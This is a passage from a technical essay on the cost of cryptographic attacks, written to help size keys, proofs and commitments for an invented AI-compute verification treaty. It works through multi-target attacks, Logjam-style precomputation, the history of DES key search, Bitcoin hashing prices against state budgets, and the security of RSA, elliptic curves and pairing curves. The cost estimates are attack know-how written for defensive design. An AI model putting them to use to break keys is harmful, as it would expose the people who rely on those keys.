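operations, so a one-in-a-million chance against a 128-bit cipher key costs about 2^108.

The chance that an attack on an elliptic-curve key succeeds grows with the square of the work, as it does for collisions, so half the work gives a quarter of the chance. At the k-bit security level, a chance p of success therefore takes about √p × 2^k operations. A one-in-a-million chance at the 128-bit level takes about 2^118 operations.

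Luck helps very little in factoring. Bernstein notes that with the best method, the number field sieve, the chance of success rises very quickly from almost zero to near certainty once the attacker has done enough computation.

These differences matter because a state without the resources for a full attack might still have a 40% chance of success. Bernstein designs systems so that an attacker who uses all its resources has at most one chance in a billion. For key guessing and proofs, this requires a security level 30 bits above the attacker's capacity. Against a state that can perform 2^90 operations, a cipher key would need 120 bits of security. Under the square rule, an elliptic-curve key or a hash would need only 105.

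### Correct for many targets

An attacker that would be satisfied with any one of N keys can sometimes test each guess against all of them at once. The work to find one then falls to about 2^k / N. With both corrections, a chance p of hitting at least one target costs about

p × 2^k / N

operations. In bits, the cost is k − log₂ N − log₂(1/p). A million targets therefore cost 20 bits. If the attacker also accepts one chance in a thousand, a 128-bit key gives only 98 bits of protection.

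Bernstein describes an attack by Chatterjee, Menezes and Sarkar in which the attacker obtains an authenticator for the same message from each of 2^20 users, who all have different 80-bit keys. The attacker then computes the authenticator with one guessed key after another and looks up each result in the list. Because every user authenticated the same message, one computation tests a guess against every user's key, and the attacker can expect a match after about 2^60 guesses.

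Elliptic-curve keys behave differently. To attack one key, the attacker adds random amounts that it knows, which produces as many disguised copies of the key as it wants. It also generates keys whose private halves it knows, and looks for a match between the two collections. A single target already supplies an unlimited number of copies, so more real targets do nothing to speed up the first success. Bernstein compares the two cases for 2^20 keys, all at the 80-bit level:

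| Operations | Cipher keys found, on average | Elliptic-curve keys found, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 2^50 | 1/2^10 | 1/2^60 |
| 2^60 | 1 | 1/2^40 |
| 2^70 | 2^10 | 1/2^20 |
| 2^80 | 2^20 (all) | 1 |
| 2^90 | – | 2^20 (all) |

After the first elliptic-curve key is broken, each later one takes less computation. Breaking all million keys takes about 1,000 times as many operations as breaking one, or an average of 2^70 per key. But an attacker without enough computing power to break the first key recovers none. This is why Bernstein disputes NIST's equal rating of AES-128 and 256-bit curves. An attack with 2^80 operations would recover one AES-128 key from a collection of 2^48, but would almost certainly recover no key on a 256-bit curve.

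The correction therefore has to be applied carefully to the invented treaty. If the chips used elliptic-curve keys, having a million keys to attack would not make the first one easier to break. A state that wanted to hide a run on 49,000 chips would need to break all 49,000 keys, which would take about 220 times as much computation as breaking one.

Under the ML-DSA signature standard, each chip derives its key from a 256-bit random seed, so guessing any one of a million seeds would still take 2^236 attempts. But if a manufacturing fault left only 80 unpredictable bits in each seed, an attacker could find one after about 2^60 attempts. Inspectors should therefore check how the chips generate their keys, whatever the signature's official security level.

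Many filings don't help a state find collisions either, because it writes both documents itself and its search already compares every hash with every other. It could instead look for a match with a hash already on file. If each of the 200,000 filings commits to a record of a billion parts, there are about 2^48 hashes to match. This reduces the search from 2^256 attempts to 2^208, which is still far harder than finding a collision. For non-interactive proofs, each attempt tests one false claim, so the number of filings doesn't change the work needed for the first forgery.

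Where the discount applies, a salt removes it. A salt is a value, usually public, that differs for each target and is hashed with the data. Suppose each commitment contains a 128-bit secret random number, and an attacker suspects that many filings contain the same well-known dataset. The attacker can hash that dataset with one guessed number after another and compare each result with all 200,000 commitments. This lowers the security level from 128 bits to about 110. If every hash also includes the filing's serial number, each guess tests only one filing and the level returns to 128, although no single commitment becomes harder to attack.

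### Work done once and used many times

In the attacks so far, the attacker works on a particular target or group of targets. Precomputation is work the attacker can do before it has any target, and it reduces the computation needed for every later break. The best-known example comes from *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, a 2015 study of Diffie–Hellman key agreement by Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues that introduced the Logjam attack.

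In conventional Diffie–Hellman, both parties use a large public prime p and a public number g. Each chooses a secret number x and sends the other the remainder when g^x is divided by p. An eavesdropper who can recover x from that remainder can read the conversation. Choosing good primes takes effort, so millions of servers used the same few, copied from standards or built into software.

The number field sieve can solve both this problem and factoring. It first collects a huge number of relations between small primes, then solves a system of equations to obtain a table of their secret exponents, or logarithms. These steps depend only on p. The attacker doesn't use the message it wants to break until the last step, when it expresses the message in terms of numbers in the table.

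Adrian and colleagues tested this on 512-bit primes, which remained in web software because of American export rules from the 1990s. The precomputation took a week for each prime. After that, they could break an individual key exchange in a median of 70 seconds. One prime, built into the Apache web server, accounted for 82% of the vulnerable sites. A flaw in the web's encryption protocol also let an attacker force modern browsers to use these weak primes.

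For 1,024-bit primes, which were then in normal use, they could only estimate the cost:

| | 512-bit prime (measured) | 1,024-bit prime (2015 estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Precomputation, once per prime | 1 week on a cluster | 45 million core-years |
| Each later break | 70 seconds on one server | 30 core-days |

A core-year is one processor core running for a year. At the 1,024-bit size, the precomputation costs as much as about 550 million later breaks. Nobody would pay that to read one conversation, but the same few primes protected a large part of the internet. Work on a single prime would have let an eavesdropper read connections to 18% of the million most popular websites that used encryption. A second prime would have exposed 66% of the servers for a common type of virtual private network (VPN) and 26% of those for SSH, which administrators use to control computers remotely. (These are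 shares of servers, and the share of traffic may have been different.)

Adrian and colleagues estimated that special hardware able to do one such precomputation a year would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The US cryptologic budget, which includes the NSA, was $10.5 billion in 2012. The researchers also examined documents leaked by Edward Snowden, which describe the NSA passively decrypting VPN traffic with a target of 100,000 keys an hour. The NSA's decryption system needed to capture both sides of the opening exchange, as an attack on Diffie–Hellman would. The researchers considered this consistent with the NSA breaking 1,024-bit primes, but accepted that it might have used another method.

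When Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019) republished *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, they lowered their estimates to about 6 million core-years for the precomputation and roughly $13 million for the hardware. They did so partly because software had improved, and partly because researchers had completed the 768-bit case in 2016 with about 5,000 core-years instead of the 36,500 originally predicted. They warned that such estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

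The obvious lesson for a treaty is to avoid shared values, but Bernstein thinks this misses the point. Batch attacks exist against many systems, and what matters is whether they are feasible. Giving a thousand sites their own 1,024-bit primes would multiply the total precomputation by at most a thousand. According to the 2015 study, moving everyone to one shared 2,048-bit prime makes it about a billion times harder. Both studies recommended elliptic curves, where known attacks gain less from precomputation. (A quantum computer would break either method.)

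The reduction in work per key depends on whether precomputation is counted. *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete* (Bernstein and Lange, 2013) analyzes attacks without counting it. For P-256, a widely used 256-bit curve, the paper describes a precomputed table of about 2^85 entries that would reduce the work of breaking each key from 2^128 operations to about 2^86. The usual formal definition of security counts only the time to run an attack, not prepare it, so by that definition P-256 has well under 128 bits of security.

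But building the table would take about 2^170 operations, far more than breaking a key directly. Even with the table built, the attacker would need hardware to store it. When Bernstein and Lange multiplied the chip area by the running time, the product was again about 2^128, so the advantage disappeared. They concluded that users had nothing to worry about and that the definition needed fixing.

The same approach is less far-fetched at lower security levels. Martin Hellman showed how to attack a cipher with a table prepared by encrypting one fixed message under a huge number of keys. For a cipher with k-bit keys, the table has about 2^(2k/3) entries, and recovering each later key takes about 2^(2k/3) operations. At 80 bits, a state that had once performed about 2^80 operations could recover each further key with about 2^53, if the key had been used to encrypt the same message. Using a fresh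 random value in every encryption prevents this.

A treaty's technical annex should therefore give two figures for each method: the total work for the first break, including preparation, and the work for each later break. The second figure hardly matters if a state cannot manage the first break. If a state might just manage it, the treaty's drafters should assume that the state will break every key of that kind.

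### Shorten the time available

Fresh random values can also limit the time a cheater has to find a collision. Suppose the inspectors publish a new random value one week before each filing is due, and the input to every hash in the filing must begin with it. Collisions the state found earlier are then useless, so it has one week to search instead of up to 20 years, or about a thousandth of the time. Because of the square rule, its chance of finding a collision with the same hardware falls by a factor of about a million.

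The random value has to come at the beginning of each filing. With SHA-256 and similar functions, two colliding openings of equal length still collide when the same text follows both. If the random value came at the end, a state that had found one such pair could append any later value and reuse the pair in filing after filing.

For non-interactive proofs, the random value goes into the hash that produces the first challenge. This reduces the cheater's chance only in proportion to the time available, by a factor of about a thousand, or 10 bits. The period must also be long enough for an honest state to finish its proof, which could take much longer than a week for a large computation.

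Replacing the chips' signing keys every year would similarly limit an attack on each key to a year. The firmware key is harder to replace, because the chips must recognise the new one, so it may have to last for the whole treaty. Nothing can shorten the 30 years available to someone trying to read a record they already hold.

With weekly notice of random values, yearly chip keys and verifiers that keep their own copies of the logs, the invented treaty has these attacks and deadlines:

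| Attack | Kind of work | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Forge a non-interactive proof | Private hash attempts, each testing one false claim | The filing date, one week or more after the random value appears |
| Prepare two data sets with one commitment | Collision search | The filing date, one week after the random value appears |
| Recover a chip's signing key | Computing the private key from the public key, or guessing its seed | The date the false log is due, at most a year after the key's first use |
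| Recover the firmware key | The same, for a single key | Before the run that the false firmware would hide, at the latest in 2046 |
| Read a committed record from its hash | Guessing the data and its secret random number | 30 years after filing, at the latest in 2076 |
| Read a record from a recorded transmission | Breaking the key establishment or the cipher | 30 years after filing, at the latest in 2076 |
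| Pass a live challenge or random inspection | None that helps, unless the commitment also fails | The moment of the challenge |

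## Price the work against a state's budget

Guessing a cipher key, forging a non-interactive proof and searching for a collision all consist of repeating one small computation a huge number of times. A state can run as many copies of the necessary circuit as it can afford and power, so outsiders can estimate the price of these attacks. This way of estimating goes back to a long argument about a 56-bit cipher.

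### How a 56-bit key got a price

The US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. Its 56-bit key has about 72 quadrillion possible values. Whitfield Diffie, a co-inventor of public-key cryptography, read the proposal in 1975 and estimated that a $650 million machine could find a key in a week. Diffie recalled in *Foreword* (1998) that further work with Martin Hellman lowered the estimate to $20 million and one day, and that they published the result in 1977.

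Wiener (1993), in *Efficient DES Key Search*, designed a machine for finding DES keys down to its individual logic gates. Each chip would cost $10.50 and test 50 million keys a second, the same rate as 2,500 workstations of the time. A $1 million machine would find a key in 3.5 hours on average, and development would cost another $500,000.

US officials continued to describe DES as very hard to break. In June 1997, William Crowell, the NSA's deputy director, told a congressional committee that 78,000 computers had needed 96 days to break one message, and that the same effort against a 64-bit key would take 7,000 years. The correct figure is about 67 years, because a 64-bit key has eight more bits than a DES key, which multiplies the work by 256. In March 1998, Robert Litt of the Justice Department told senators that breaking a 56-bit key had taken 14,000 Pentium-class computers more than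 four months, and that the FBI obviously had no such resources.

These estimates assumed ordinary computers, which are slow at DES. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil-liberties group, paid for a machine to show what custom chips could do. Rambus' *Record Breaking DES Key Search Completed* describes more than 1,800 custom chips in six recycled Sun cabinets. Each chip had 24 search units. A unit decrypted the message with one key, checked whether the result looked like text, and moved on to the next key if it did not. An ordinary PC examined the few keys that passed.

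The machine tested about 90 billion keys a second. On 15 July 1998 it won a public contest by finding a key in 56 hours, after about a quarter of the search. The average would have been 4.6 days. The project cost less than $250,000, and EFF's *Overview* reports a team of fewer than ten people, none of them full-time.

Multiplying each machine's price by the days it needs for an average key puts the estimates on one scale:

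| Date | Machine | Price | Time per key | Price × days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Diffie's first estimate | $650 million | 1 week | $4.6 billion |
| 1977 | Diffie and Hellman's estimate | $20 million | 1 day | $20 million |
| 1993 | Wiener's design | $1 million | 3.5 hours | $150,000 |
| 1998 | EFF's machine, as built | $250,000 | 4.6 days | $1.2 million |

EFF's machine needed about eight times as many dollar-days (machine cost multiplied by search time) as Wiener's design, although it came five years later. EFF bought its chips in a small batch and had to pay for the design work from the same budget. A careful cost estimate on paper can therefore be too low by about three bits, or a factor of eight. Litt's comparison overestimated the cost by much more. At $2,000 each, 14,000 computers running for four months come to about 3.4 billion dollar-days, nearly 3,000 times EFF's figure.

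Six months later, EFF's machine and nearly 100,000 PCs on the internet together found another key in 22 hours and 15 minutes, according to EFF's *Cracking DES*. They tested 245 billion keys a second, and the $250,000 machine contributed more than a third of that. Diffie also pointed out that a public network is no use to a real codebreaker, who needs private hardware to keep the work secret.

### The advice of 1996

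Two years before EFF's machine, seven cryptographers, including Diffie and Wiener, had turned prices like these into recommended key lengths. Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996), in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*, started from the attacker's budget, worked out the best hardware it could buy, and chose a key length that would hold against it:

| Attacker | Budget | Average time to find a 56-bit key | Key length needed in late 1995 |
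|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker | $400 | 38 years | 50 bits |
| Small business | $10,000 | 556 days | 55 bits |
| Corporate department | $300,000 | 3 hours | 60 bits |
| Big company | $10 million | 6 minutes | 70 bits |
| Intelligence agency | $300 million | 12 seconds | 75 bits |

The last three rows assume an ASIC, a chip built for one task. At 75 bits, the intelligence agency would need about 70 days and $19 million for each key. Blaze and colleagues assumed that computing power per dollar would double every 18 months, which adds about 14 bits to the key length needed over 20 years. They recommended at least 90 bits for new systems.

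The advice lasted as long as intended. In early 2016 the Bitcoin network, the world's largest collection of hashing machines, computed roughly 10^18 hashes a second. It would have needed about 40 years to compute 2^90 hashes at that rate, compared with two weeks today.

### What a hash costs today

Bitcoin mining is the best public evidence of what hashing costs, because thousands of competing companies buy ASICs, chips that only compute hashes. A miner repeatedly changes a number in a block of transactions and hashes the block until the hash falls below a target. The first miner to succeed collects new bitcoins and fees.

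Nobody counts the machines. Analysts infer the network's hash rate from the difficulty, a number that the network resets every 2,016 blocks so that a block arrives every ten minutes on average. At difficulty D, a block takes about D × 2^32 hashes, so the hash rate is

D × 2^32 / 600 seconds.

BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026) gives a difficulty of 145.09 trillion from 27 November 2026, which corresponds to 1.04 × 10^21 hashes a second across the Bitcoin network. Blocks are found at random, so an estimate from 2,016 of them is accurate to about 2%. According to Harper and Farahani's *Luxor Hashrate Lookback Series* (2025), the network first averaged more than 10^21 hashes a second over a week in September 2025. The rate has grown little since then, and 10^21 is a convenient round figure.

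Miners measure efficiency in joules per terahash (J/TH), the energy for a trillion hashes. TheEnergyMag's *Bitmain Unveils S23 Bitcoin Miner Touting 9.5 J/TH Efficiency* (2025) describes the water-cooled Antminer S23 Hydro, which computes 580 trillion hashes a second on 5,510 watts. It can compute 2^56 hashes in about two minutes. *Luxor Hashrate Lookback Series — July 2026* (Harper, Dorey and colleagues, 2026) estimates that machines already in use average 20.2 J/TH.

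Hashing also has a market price, which miners call the hashprice. It is the expected daily revenue from one petahash a second (PH/s), or 10^15 hashes a second. *Bitcoin Miners Face Record Pressure With Hashprice Below $20* (Belov, 2026) reports a hashprice of $19.04 on 6 December 2026, the lowest on record. It was $39.33 at the end of August, according to *Luxor Hashrate Lookback Series — August 2026* (Harper, Dorey and colleagues, 2026), and averaged about $51 in 2025. The highest of these figures is about 2.7 times the lowest, a difference of less than 1.5 bits.

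Mining revenue only approximates what a state would pay, because the state would probably own its machines. ForkLog gives the S23's launch price as $30 per terahash a second before discounts. Over five years of continuous use, that comes to about $16 a day for each PH/s. Electricity adds $11 at 4.8 cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh), the average that Harper and colleagues estimate for miners. The total of $27, excluding buildings and staff, is close enough to the market price for this purpose. Today's price is lower because miners who have already paid for their machines keep running them as long as revenue covers the electricity. At $19.04, revenue no longer covers the average machine's electricity.

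A price of $20 per PH/s per day is therefore slightly generous to the attacker, which is the right direction for a defender's estimate. For a security level of k bits:

1. The time for the whole Bitcoin network is 2^k / 10^21 seconds.
2. The energy on the S23 is 2^k × 9.5 × 10^-12 joules. Dividing by 3.6 million converts it to kWh.
3. One PH/s computes 10^15 × 86,400 hashes a day, so each hash costs $20 / (8.64 × 10^19), or 2.3 × 10^-19 dollars. The cost is that figure times 2^k.

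At 80 bits, 2^80 is 1.2 × 10^24. Dividing by 10^21 gives about 1,200 seconds. The energy is 1.15 × 10^13 joules, or 3.2 million kWh, and the cost is about $280,000. The other levels follow in the same way:

| Security level | Time for the Bitcoin network | Electricity | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 bits | 72 microseconds | 0.2 kWh | 2 cents |
| 64 bits | 18 milliseconds | 49 kWh | $4 |
| 80 bits | 20 minutes | 3.2 million kWh | $280,000 |
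| 90 bits | 14 days | 3.3 TWh | $290 million |
| 100 bits | 40 years | 3,300 TWh | $290 billion |
| 112 bits | 165,000 years | 14 million TWh | $1.2 × 10^15 |
| 128 bits | 11 billion years | 9 × 10^11 TWh | $8 × 10^19 |

(A terawatt-hour, TWh, is a billion kWh. The world uses about 30,000 TWh of electricity a year.)

Breaking an 80-bit commitment or proof now costs about as much as EFF's machine cost to build. An attack at 100 bits would consume about a tenth of the world's annual electricity, and one at 112 bits would cost roughly ten times the world's yearly economic output.

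### Three budgets

A treaty drafter also needs to know what a state could spend. Three budgets cover most of the range.

The smallest budget is for a covert programme. In 1996, Blaze and colleagues assumed a budget of $300 million for an intelligence agency, which they noted was less than the cost of the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship the US built to salvage a Russian submarine. Inflation has roughly doubled that sum, so $1 billion a year is a reasonable upper estimate for a programme that few officials know about.

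A national codebreaking budget can be estimated from the leaked US cryptologic budget of $10.5 billion for 2012. The published total for the US National Intelligence Program rose from $53.9 billion in 2012 to $76.5 billion in 2024. If codebreaking kept its share of that total, it received about $15 billion in 2024. Much of this pays for interception and staff, so spending all of it on one attack would be extreme.

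The largest budget is one on the scale of the AI boom. The biggest American technology companies are together spending around $700 billion in 2026, mostly on data centres. No state has ever spent that much on breaking a code, but a drafter who wants an upper limit can use that figure.

| Yearly budget | Hashes a second | Power needed | Hashes in a year | Hashes in a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1.4 × 10^20 | 1.3 gigawatts | 2^92 | 2^86 |
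| $15 billion | 2.1 × 10^21 | 20 gigawatts | 2^96 | 2^90 |
| $700 billion | 9.6 × 10^22 | 910 gigawatts | 2^101 | 2^96 |

The largest machine would use nearly twice as much electricity as the United States, so a state would be limited by its power supply long before its budget. A state that somehow secured 100 gigawatts could compute about 2^98 hashes a year.

For key guessing and proof forging, the chance of success is the budget divided by the cost of the full attack. At 100 bits, the $15 billion budget gives about one chance in 20 of succeeding within a year. At 112 bits, the chance is one in 80,000 with the $15 billion budget and one in 1,700 with the $700 billion budget. At 128 bits, the chances fall to one in five billion and one in 110 million.

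A 112-bit proof fails Bernstein's limit of one chance in a billion against all three budgets. A 128-bit proof meets the limit against the first two and narrowly fails against the impossible 910-gigawatt machine. With the invented treaty's weekly random value, it meets the limit against that machine too, because a state with one week instead of a year has only one chance in six billion. The weekly value also limits the $15 billion machine to about 2^90 hashes per filing, if the honest proof takes no more than a week to compute.

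Collision searches are harder to finish by luck, because a search that completes a small fraction of the required work has a chance of success of roughly that fraction squared. Even the largest machine, running for a year against a 256-bit hash, would have about a one in 10^16 chance of finding a collision.

### AI chips are poor hashing machines

The parties to an agreement on AI computing will own huge numbers of AI chips, but these would be almost useless for attacking the hash functions in the treaty's cryptography. Judging by password-cracking speeds on similar graphics chips, an NVIDIA H100 computes roughly 10 billion Bitcoin hashes a second. An S23 Hydro Bitcoin miner computes about 58,000 times as many on about eight times the power.

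If a state diverted all million chips in the invented treaty, and all were H100s, they would compute about 10^16 hashes a second. That is as much as 17 mining machines with a combined list price of around $300,000. At that rate, 2^80 hashes would take almost four years. The chips are slow at hashing because much of their area is devoted to multiplying matrices of low-precision numbers, which hashing doesn't use. Even if the estimate for the H100 is too low by a factor of ten, the million chips would match only about 170 mining machines, with a combined list price of around $3 million.

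The AI industry's chip factories and data centres would help a codebreaker more than its AI chips would. A state that can manufacture advanced AI chips can use the same factories to make hashing ASICs. It could also replace the AI chips in a one-gigawatt data centre with about 180,000 machines like the S23, which together would perform 2^91 hashes a year. Inspectors who count only AI chips would miss both the ASIC production and the converted data centre's hashing capacity.

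AI chips are programmable, though, and have a lot of fast memory. That makes them more useful for attacks that researchers are still improving or that move a lot of data.

### Where these prices can mislead

Bitcoin machines can hash only Bitcoin data, so the state would have to design its own chip. A design for a modern factory might cost tens of millions of dollars. That would be prohibitive for an attack on 80 bits if the chip had no other use, but it hardly matters in a $290 million attack on 90 bits.

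The computation needed for one attempt also varies with the function. Blaze and colleagues thought that differences between ciphers, such as slow key setup, would change the effective key length by no more than about eight bits. For a non-interactive proof, an attempt may take one hash or thousands, depending on what the cheater has to recompute. A drafter who doesn't know the number should assume one hash per attempt.

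The prices also leave out memory, so they are too low for attacks that rely on large tables. Wiener's chip was cheap partly because it needed almost no outside data once it had started, and Bitcoin chips have the same advantage. Even so, boards, controllers and frames made up about 40% of the cost of Wiener's machine.

Secrecy also limits how much power a state can use. The $1 billion programme would need 1.3 gigawatts, as much as a large nuclear reactor produces, and all of it becomes heat that satellites can detect. A state that wanted to stay hidden might use only 100 megawatts, an ordinary size for a data centre. With S23-class chips, it would perform about 2^88 hashes a year and reach 2^90 in under four years. It could call the site a Bitcoin mine, since a hall of codebreaking ASICs would look much the same from outside and draw the same steady power. Proofs and commitments that allow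 years of preparation could therefore face an attack of 2^90 hashes even from a state that spends less than $100 million a year.

All these figures assume that the key or random number is as unpredictable as its length suggests. In July 2026, thieves began emptying Bitcoin wallets that relied on Coldcard security devices. Harper and colleagues explain that a firmware error from March 2021 had made some devices generate keys from a weak software random number generator. Keys that should have had 128 to 256 bits of strength had as little as 40 to 80. The thieves took about $116 million from more than 5,200 addresses. Searching 2^40 possibilities costs less than a millionth of a dollar at the prices above, yet the error had gone unexploited for five years.

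### The same attacks in 20 years

The invented treaty runs until 2046, and by then each hash will cost less. Arjen Lenstra and Eric Verheul published the best-known projection in 2001, in *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes*. (The website *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation* lists it first among its sources.) They assumed that DES was good enough for commercial use in 1982, that computing per dollar would double every 18 months and that attackers' budgets would double every ten years. For a cipher with no flaw, this gives a minimum key length in year y of

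56 + (y − 1982) × (2/3 + 1/10) bits.

The formula gives about 90 bits for 2026, 105 for 2046 and 128 for 2076, when the invented treaty's last secrets expire.

The hardware part can be checked against EFF's machine. If it had run for three years, each key trial would have cost about 3 × 10^-14 dollars, not counting electricity. A Bitcoin hash now costs about 130,000 times less, a fall of 17 bits in 28 years. Lenstra and Verheul's rate predicts a fall of 19 bits. The prediction was good, considering that EFF's machine was a small custom job for DES and Bitcoin hashers are mass-produced.

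The formula's assumption that budgets double every decade held up less well. The published US intelligence total grew by only 42% in the 12 years to 2024, while spending on AI data centres has grown far faster. A bigger problem for a treaty is that the formula starts from security comparable to that of DES in 1982, which was meant for businesses. Breaking the 90 bits it recommends for 2026 would cost $290 million at today's prices, which a covert programme could afford.

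Progress in hashing chips has probably slowed as well. TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2025) puts the first Bitcoin ASIC, from 2013, at 1,200 J/TH, while *How Bitdeer Is Transforming Bitcoin Mining Machines*, an article on Fidelity's site, gives 6,000. Efficiency has since improved to 9.5 J/TH, a gain of seven or nine bits in about 13 years, depending on the source. But the earliest miners used old manufacturing processes, so later ones could improve quickly by moving to newer processes. Bitmain's S9, a popular machine from 2016, used about 98 J/TH, so the last ten years brought only about three and a half bits. At that pace, 20 years would bring seven bits.

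The following costs for 2046 use seven bits as the slow case and the 14 bits of Blaze and colleagues as the fast one:

| Security level | Cost today | Cost in 2046, slow progress | Cost in 2046, fast progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 bits | $280,000 | $2,200 | $17 |
| 90 bits | $290 million | $2.2 million | $17,000 |
| 100 bits | $290 billion | $2.3 billion | $18 million |
| 112 bits | $1.2 × 10^15 | $9 trillion | $73 billion |
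| 128 bits | $8 × 10^19 | $6 × 10^17 | $5 × 10^15 |

A state could afford to break a 100-bit proof filed in 2046 on a national codebreaking budget, even if progress is slow. Whether it could afford to break a 112-bit proof depends on the forecast. With fast progress, an attack would cost about five times the $15 billion budget, but only a small part of an AI-scale budget. Nobody knows yet which forecast is right, and a treaty that used 112 bits throughout would be relying on slow progress.

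For the records that must stay secret until 2076, extending the fast trend would cut the cost of a 128-bit search to a few billion dollars, but physical limits make that unlikely. At room temperature, a circuit that discards information, as all ordinary chips do, must use at least 2.9 × 10^-21 joules for each bit it discards. If a Bitcoin hash discards about 100,000 bits, which is a rough guess, it needs at least about 3 × 10^-16 joules. The S23 uses 33,000 times as much, so only about 15 bits of improvement remain.

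At that limit, a 112-bit search would need around 400 TWh of electricity, less than Germany uses in a year, and would cost perhaps $20 billion. A 128-bit search would still need about 900 years of the world's current electricity production.

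## Test the public-key assumptions separately

The prices so far apply to attacks that repeat one small computation until it succeeds. A public key determines its private key, so an attacker who has the public key may be able to find the private key faster by exploiting the mathematical relationship between them. The security level of a public-key method is therefore the amount of computation the best published algorithm needs to solve one particular mathematical problem. A new algorithm can suddenly lower that level by dozens of bits.

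In 1977 the inventors of RSA set a public challenge based on a 129-digit number. One of them, Ronald Rivest, estimated that factoring a number of about that size would take 40 quadrillion years. Volunteers factored the challenge number in 1994, after about eight months. Faster computers explain part of the difference, but better factoring methods explain much more.

The hypothetical treaty would start with post-quantum keys but would probably still depend on older methods in places. Many chips already in data centres hold elliptic-curve or RSA keys, hybrid schemes deliberately include a conventional method, and the most compact proofs rely on elliptic curves.

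### What depends on which problem

| Problem an attacker must solve | Commitments | Signatures and key establishment | Proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factoring | Rare | RSA | Rare |
| Discrete logarithms on ordinary elliptic curves | Pedersen | ECDSA, EdDSA, SM2, elliptic-curve Diffie–Hellman | Bulletproofs |
| Discrete logarithms on pairing curves | KZG | BLS signatures | Groth16, many versions of PlonK |
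| Lattice problems | Mostly research | ML-DSA, ML-KEM | Mostly research |
| Attacks on hash functions | Hashes, Merkle trees | SLH-DSA signatures | FRI-based proofs |

Drafters should ask which problem an attacker has to solve, because a scheme's description can be misleading. *Bridging the Gap Between PHE and FHE* (2026) analyses BGN, an encryption scheme that uses an elliptic curve but fails if someone factors a number in its public key. BGN therefore needs a 3,072-bit number for 128 bits of security, as RSA does.

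The tests should also establish how much an attacker could break by solving one instance of the underlying problem. A Pedersen commitment to a number m is the curve point mG + rH, where G and H are public points and r is random. For any other m, some r gives the same point, so no amount of computing reveals which number the prover chose. This statistical security would still protect the treaty's records in 2076.

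Binding is only computational. If the prover finds the number x for which H = xG, it can pick any false value m′, solve

m + rx = m′ + r′x

for r′, and open the old commitment as m′. One discrete logarithm breaks the binding of every commitment that uses the same G and H.

Groth16 and KZG commitments have a similar weak point. Their public parameters encode a secret number, which the people who create the parameters are supposed to destroy. Anyone who recovers it can prove false statements with almost no further computation. In the invented treaty, a single set of parameters might serve all 200,000 filings, so it would need as much protection as the firmware key.

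### RSA and the number field sieve

An RSA public key contains a number N that is the product of two secret primes. Modern factoring methods look for two numbers whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by N. For N = 91, 10² and 3² both leave a remainder of 9. The difference 10 − 3 = 7 shares a factor with 91, which is 7 × 13.

For large N, such pairs are too rare to find directly, so the number field sieve, the method used in the Logjam attack, builds them from many partial relations between small primes.

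In 2020, a team that included Fabrice Boudot, Nadia Heninger and Paul Zimmermann factored RSA-250, an 829-bit challenge number, with about 2,700 core-years of computing. NIST's formula gives relative costs for other sizes, so this result allows a rough extrapolation:

| RSA key | Level by NIST's formula | Core-years |
|---|---|---|
| 829 bits | 72 bits | 2,700 (measured) |
| 1,024 bits | 80 bits | 540,000 |
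| 2,048 bits | 110 bits | 6 × 10^14 |
| 3,072 bits | 132 bits | 2 × 10^21 |

At one cent per core-hour, a 1,024-bit key would cost about $50 million to break, which a covert programme could afford. A 2,048-bit key would cost around $5 × 10^16 on ordinary processors. Custom chips would be cheaper, but the equation-solving step also needs a lot of memory and fast connections between machines.

NIST's formula may slightly overstate security. At about two billion cycles a second, 2,700 core-years come to roughly 2^67 clock cycles, five bits below the formula's 72. If the same gap applied at 2,048 bits, the key would have about 105 bits of security, which is still beyond all three budgets today.

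### Elliptic curves and the square-root attack

An elliptic-curve private key is a number x. The public key is the point Q = xG, the result of adding a fixed point G to itself x times. The multiples of G form a group of size n. Finding x from Q is the discrete logarithm problem.

The best published attack on a well-chosen curve is a collision search called Pollard's rho. The attacker computes many combinations aG + bQ until two of them give the same point. If aG + bQ = a′G + b′Q, then

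x = (a − a′) / (b′ − b),

calculated modulo n. As with hashes, this takes about √n combinations and little memory. ECDLP LIVE's *How fast can you break an elliptic curve?*, a public leaderboard for breaking curves, gives P-256 and the 384-bit curve P-384 the same levels as NIST's table. For Ed25519, the most common form of EdDSA, it puts the work at 2^126 operations because the group is slightly smaller.

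Pollard's rho works in any group. Victor Shoup proved in 1997 that an attacker who only adds and compares points cannot do much better than √n steps. A much faster attack must therefore exploit how the points are written as pairs of numbers. Researchers have found such attacks on special families of curves, which the standards avoid, but have published none that would be practical on ordinary curves such as P-256.

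Experiments provide little evidence about keys of this size. ECDLP LIVE's *Hall of Fame* still lists a 131-bit challenge from 1997 as unsolved, although solving it would take only about 2^65 operations. Nobody seems to have considered it worth the hardware. The 128-bit rating therefore depends on the fact that mathematicians have looked for a better method for 40 years and haven't published one.

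### Pairing curves

A pairing is a function that takes two curve points and returns a number in a large finite field. It satisfies

e(aP, bQ) = e(P, Q)^(ab),

so a verifier can check that hidden numbers multiply correctly without learning them. Groth16 uses this to compress a proof about a huge computation into a few hundred bytes.

The pairing also lets attackers move the problem from the curve into the field, where a version of the number field sieve works. For BN254, the first pairing curve that Ethereum supported, the curve's group has 254 bits and the field has about 12 × 254 = 3,048 bits. Designers originally rated both routes of attack at roughly 128 bits of security.

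The draft internet specification *Pairing-Friendly Curves* (Sakemi, Kanno and Wahby, 2026) traces the change to 2016, when Kim and Barbulescu published a faster sieve for such fields. The sieve has an extra advantage on BN254 because a short polynomial formula generates the curve's prime. *Praxis* (2026), a design for a new kind of encryption, uses BN254 at a 100-bit security level and cites an estimate of about 2^103 operations. *BN254 security level*, from a Zellic security audit, gives around 102 bits for both the curve and proofs that use it.

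BN254 thus lost about 25 bits of security with no change to the curve. The cryptocurrency Zcash switched to BLS12-381, whose larger field recovers most of that security. But the group order on BLS12-381 has only 255 bits, so the larger field would not help against a better attack on the curve.

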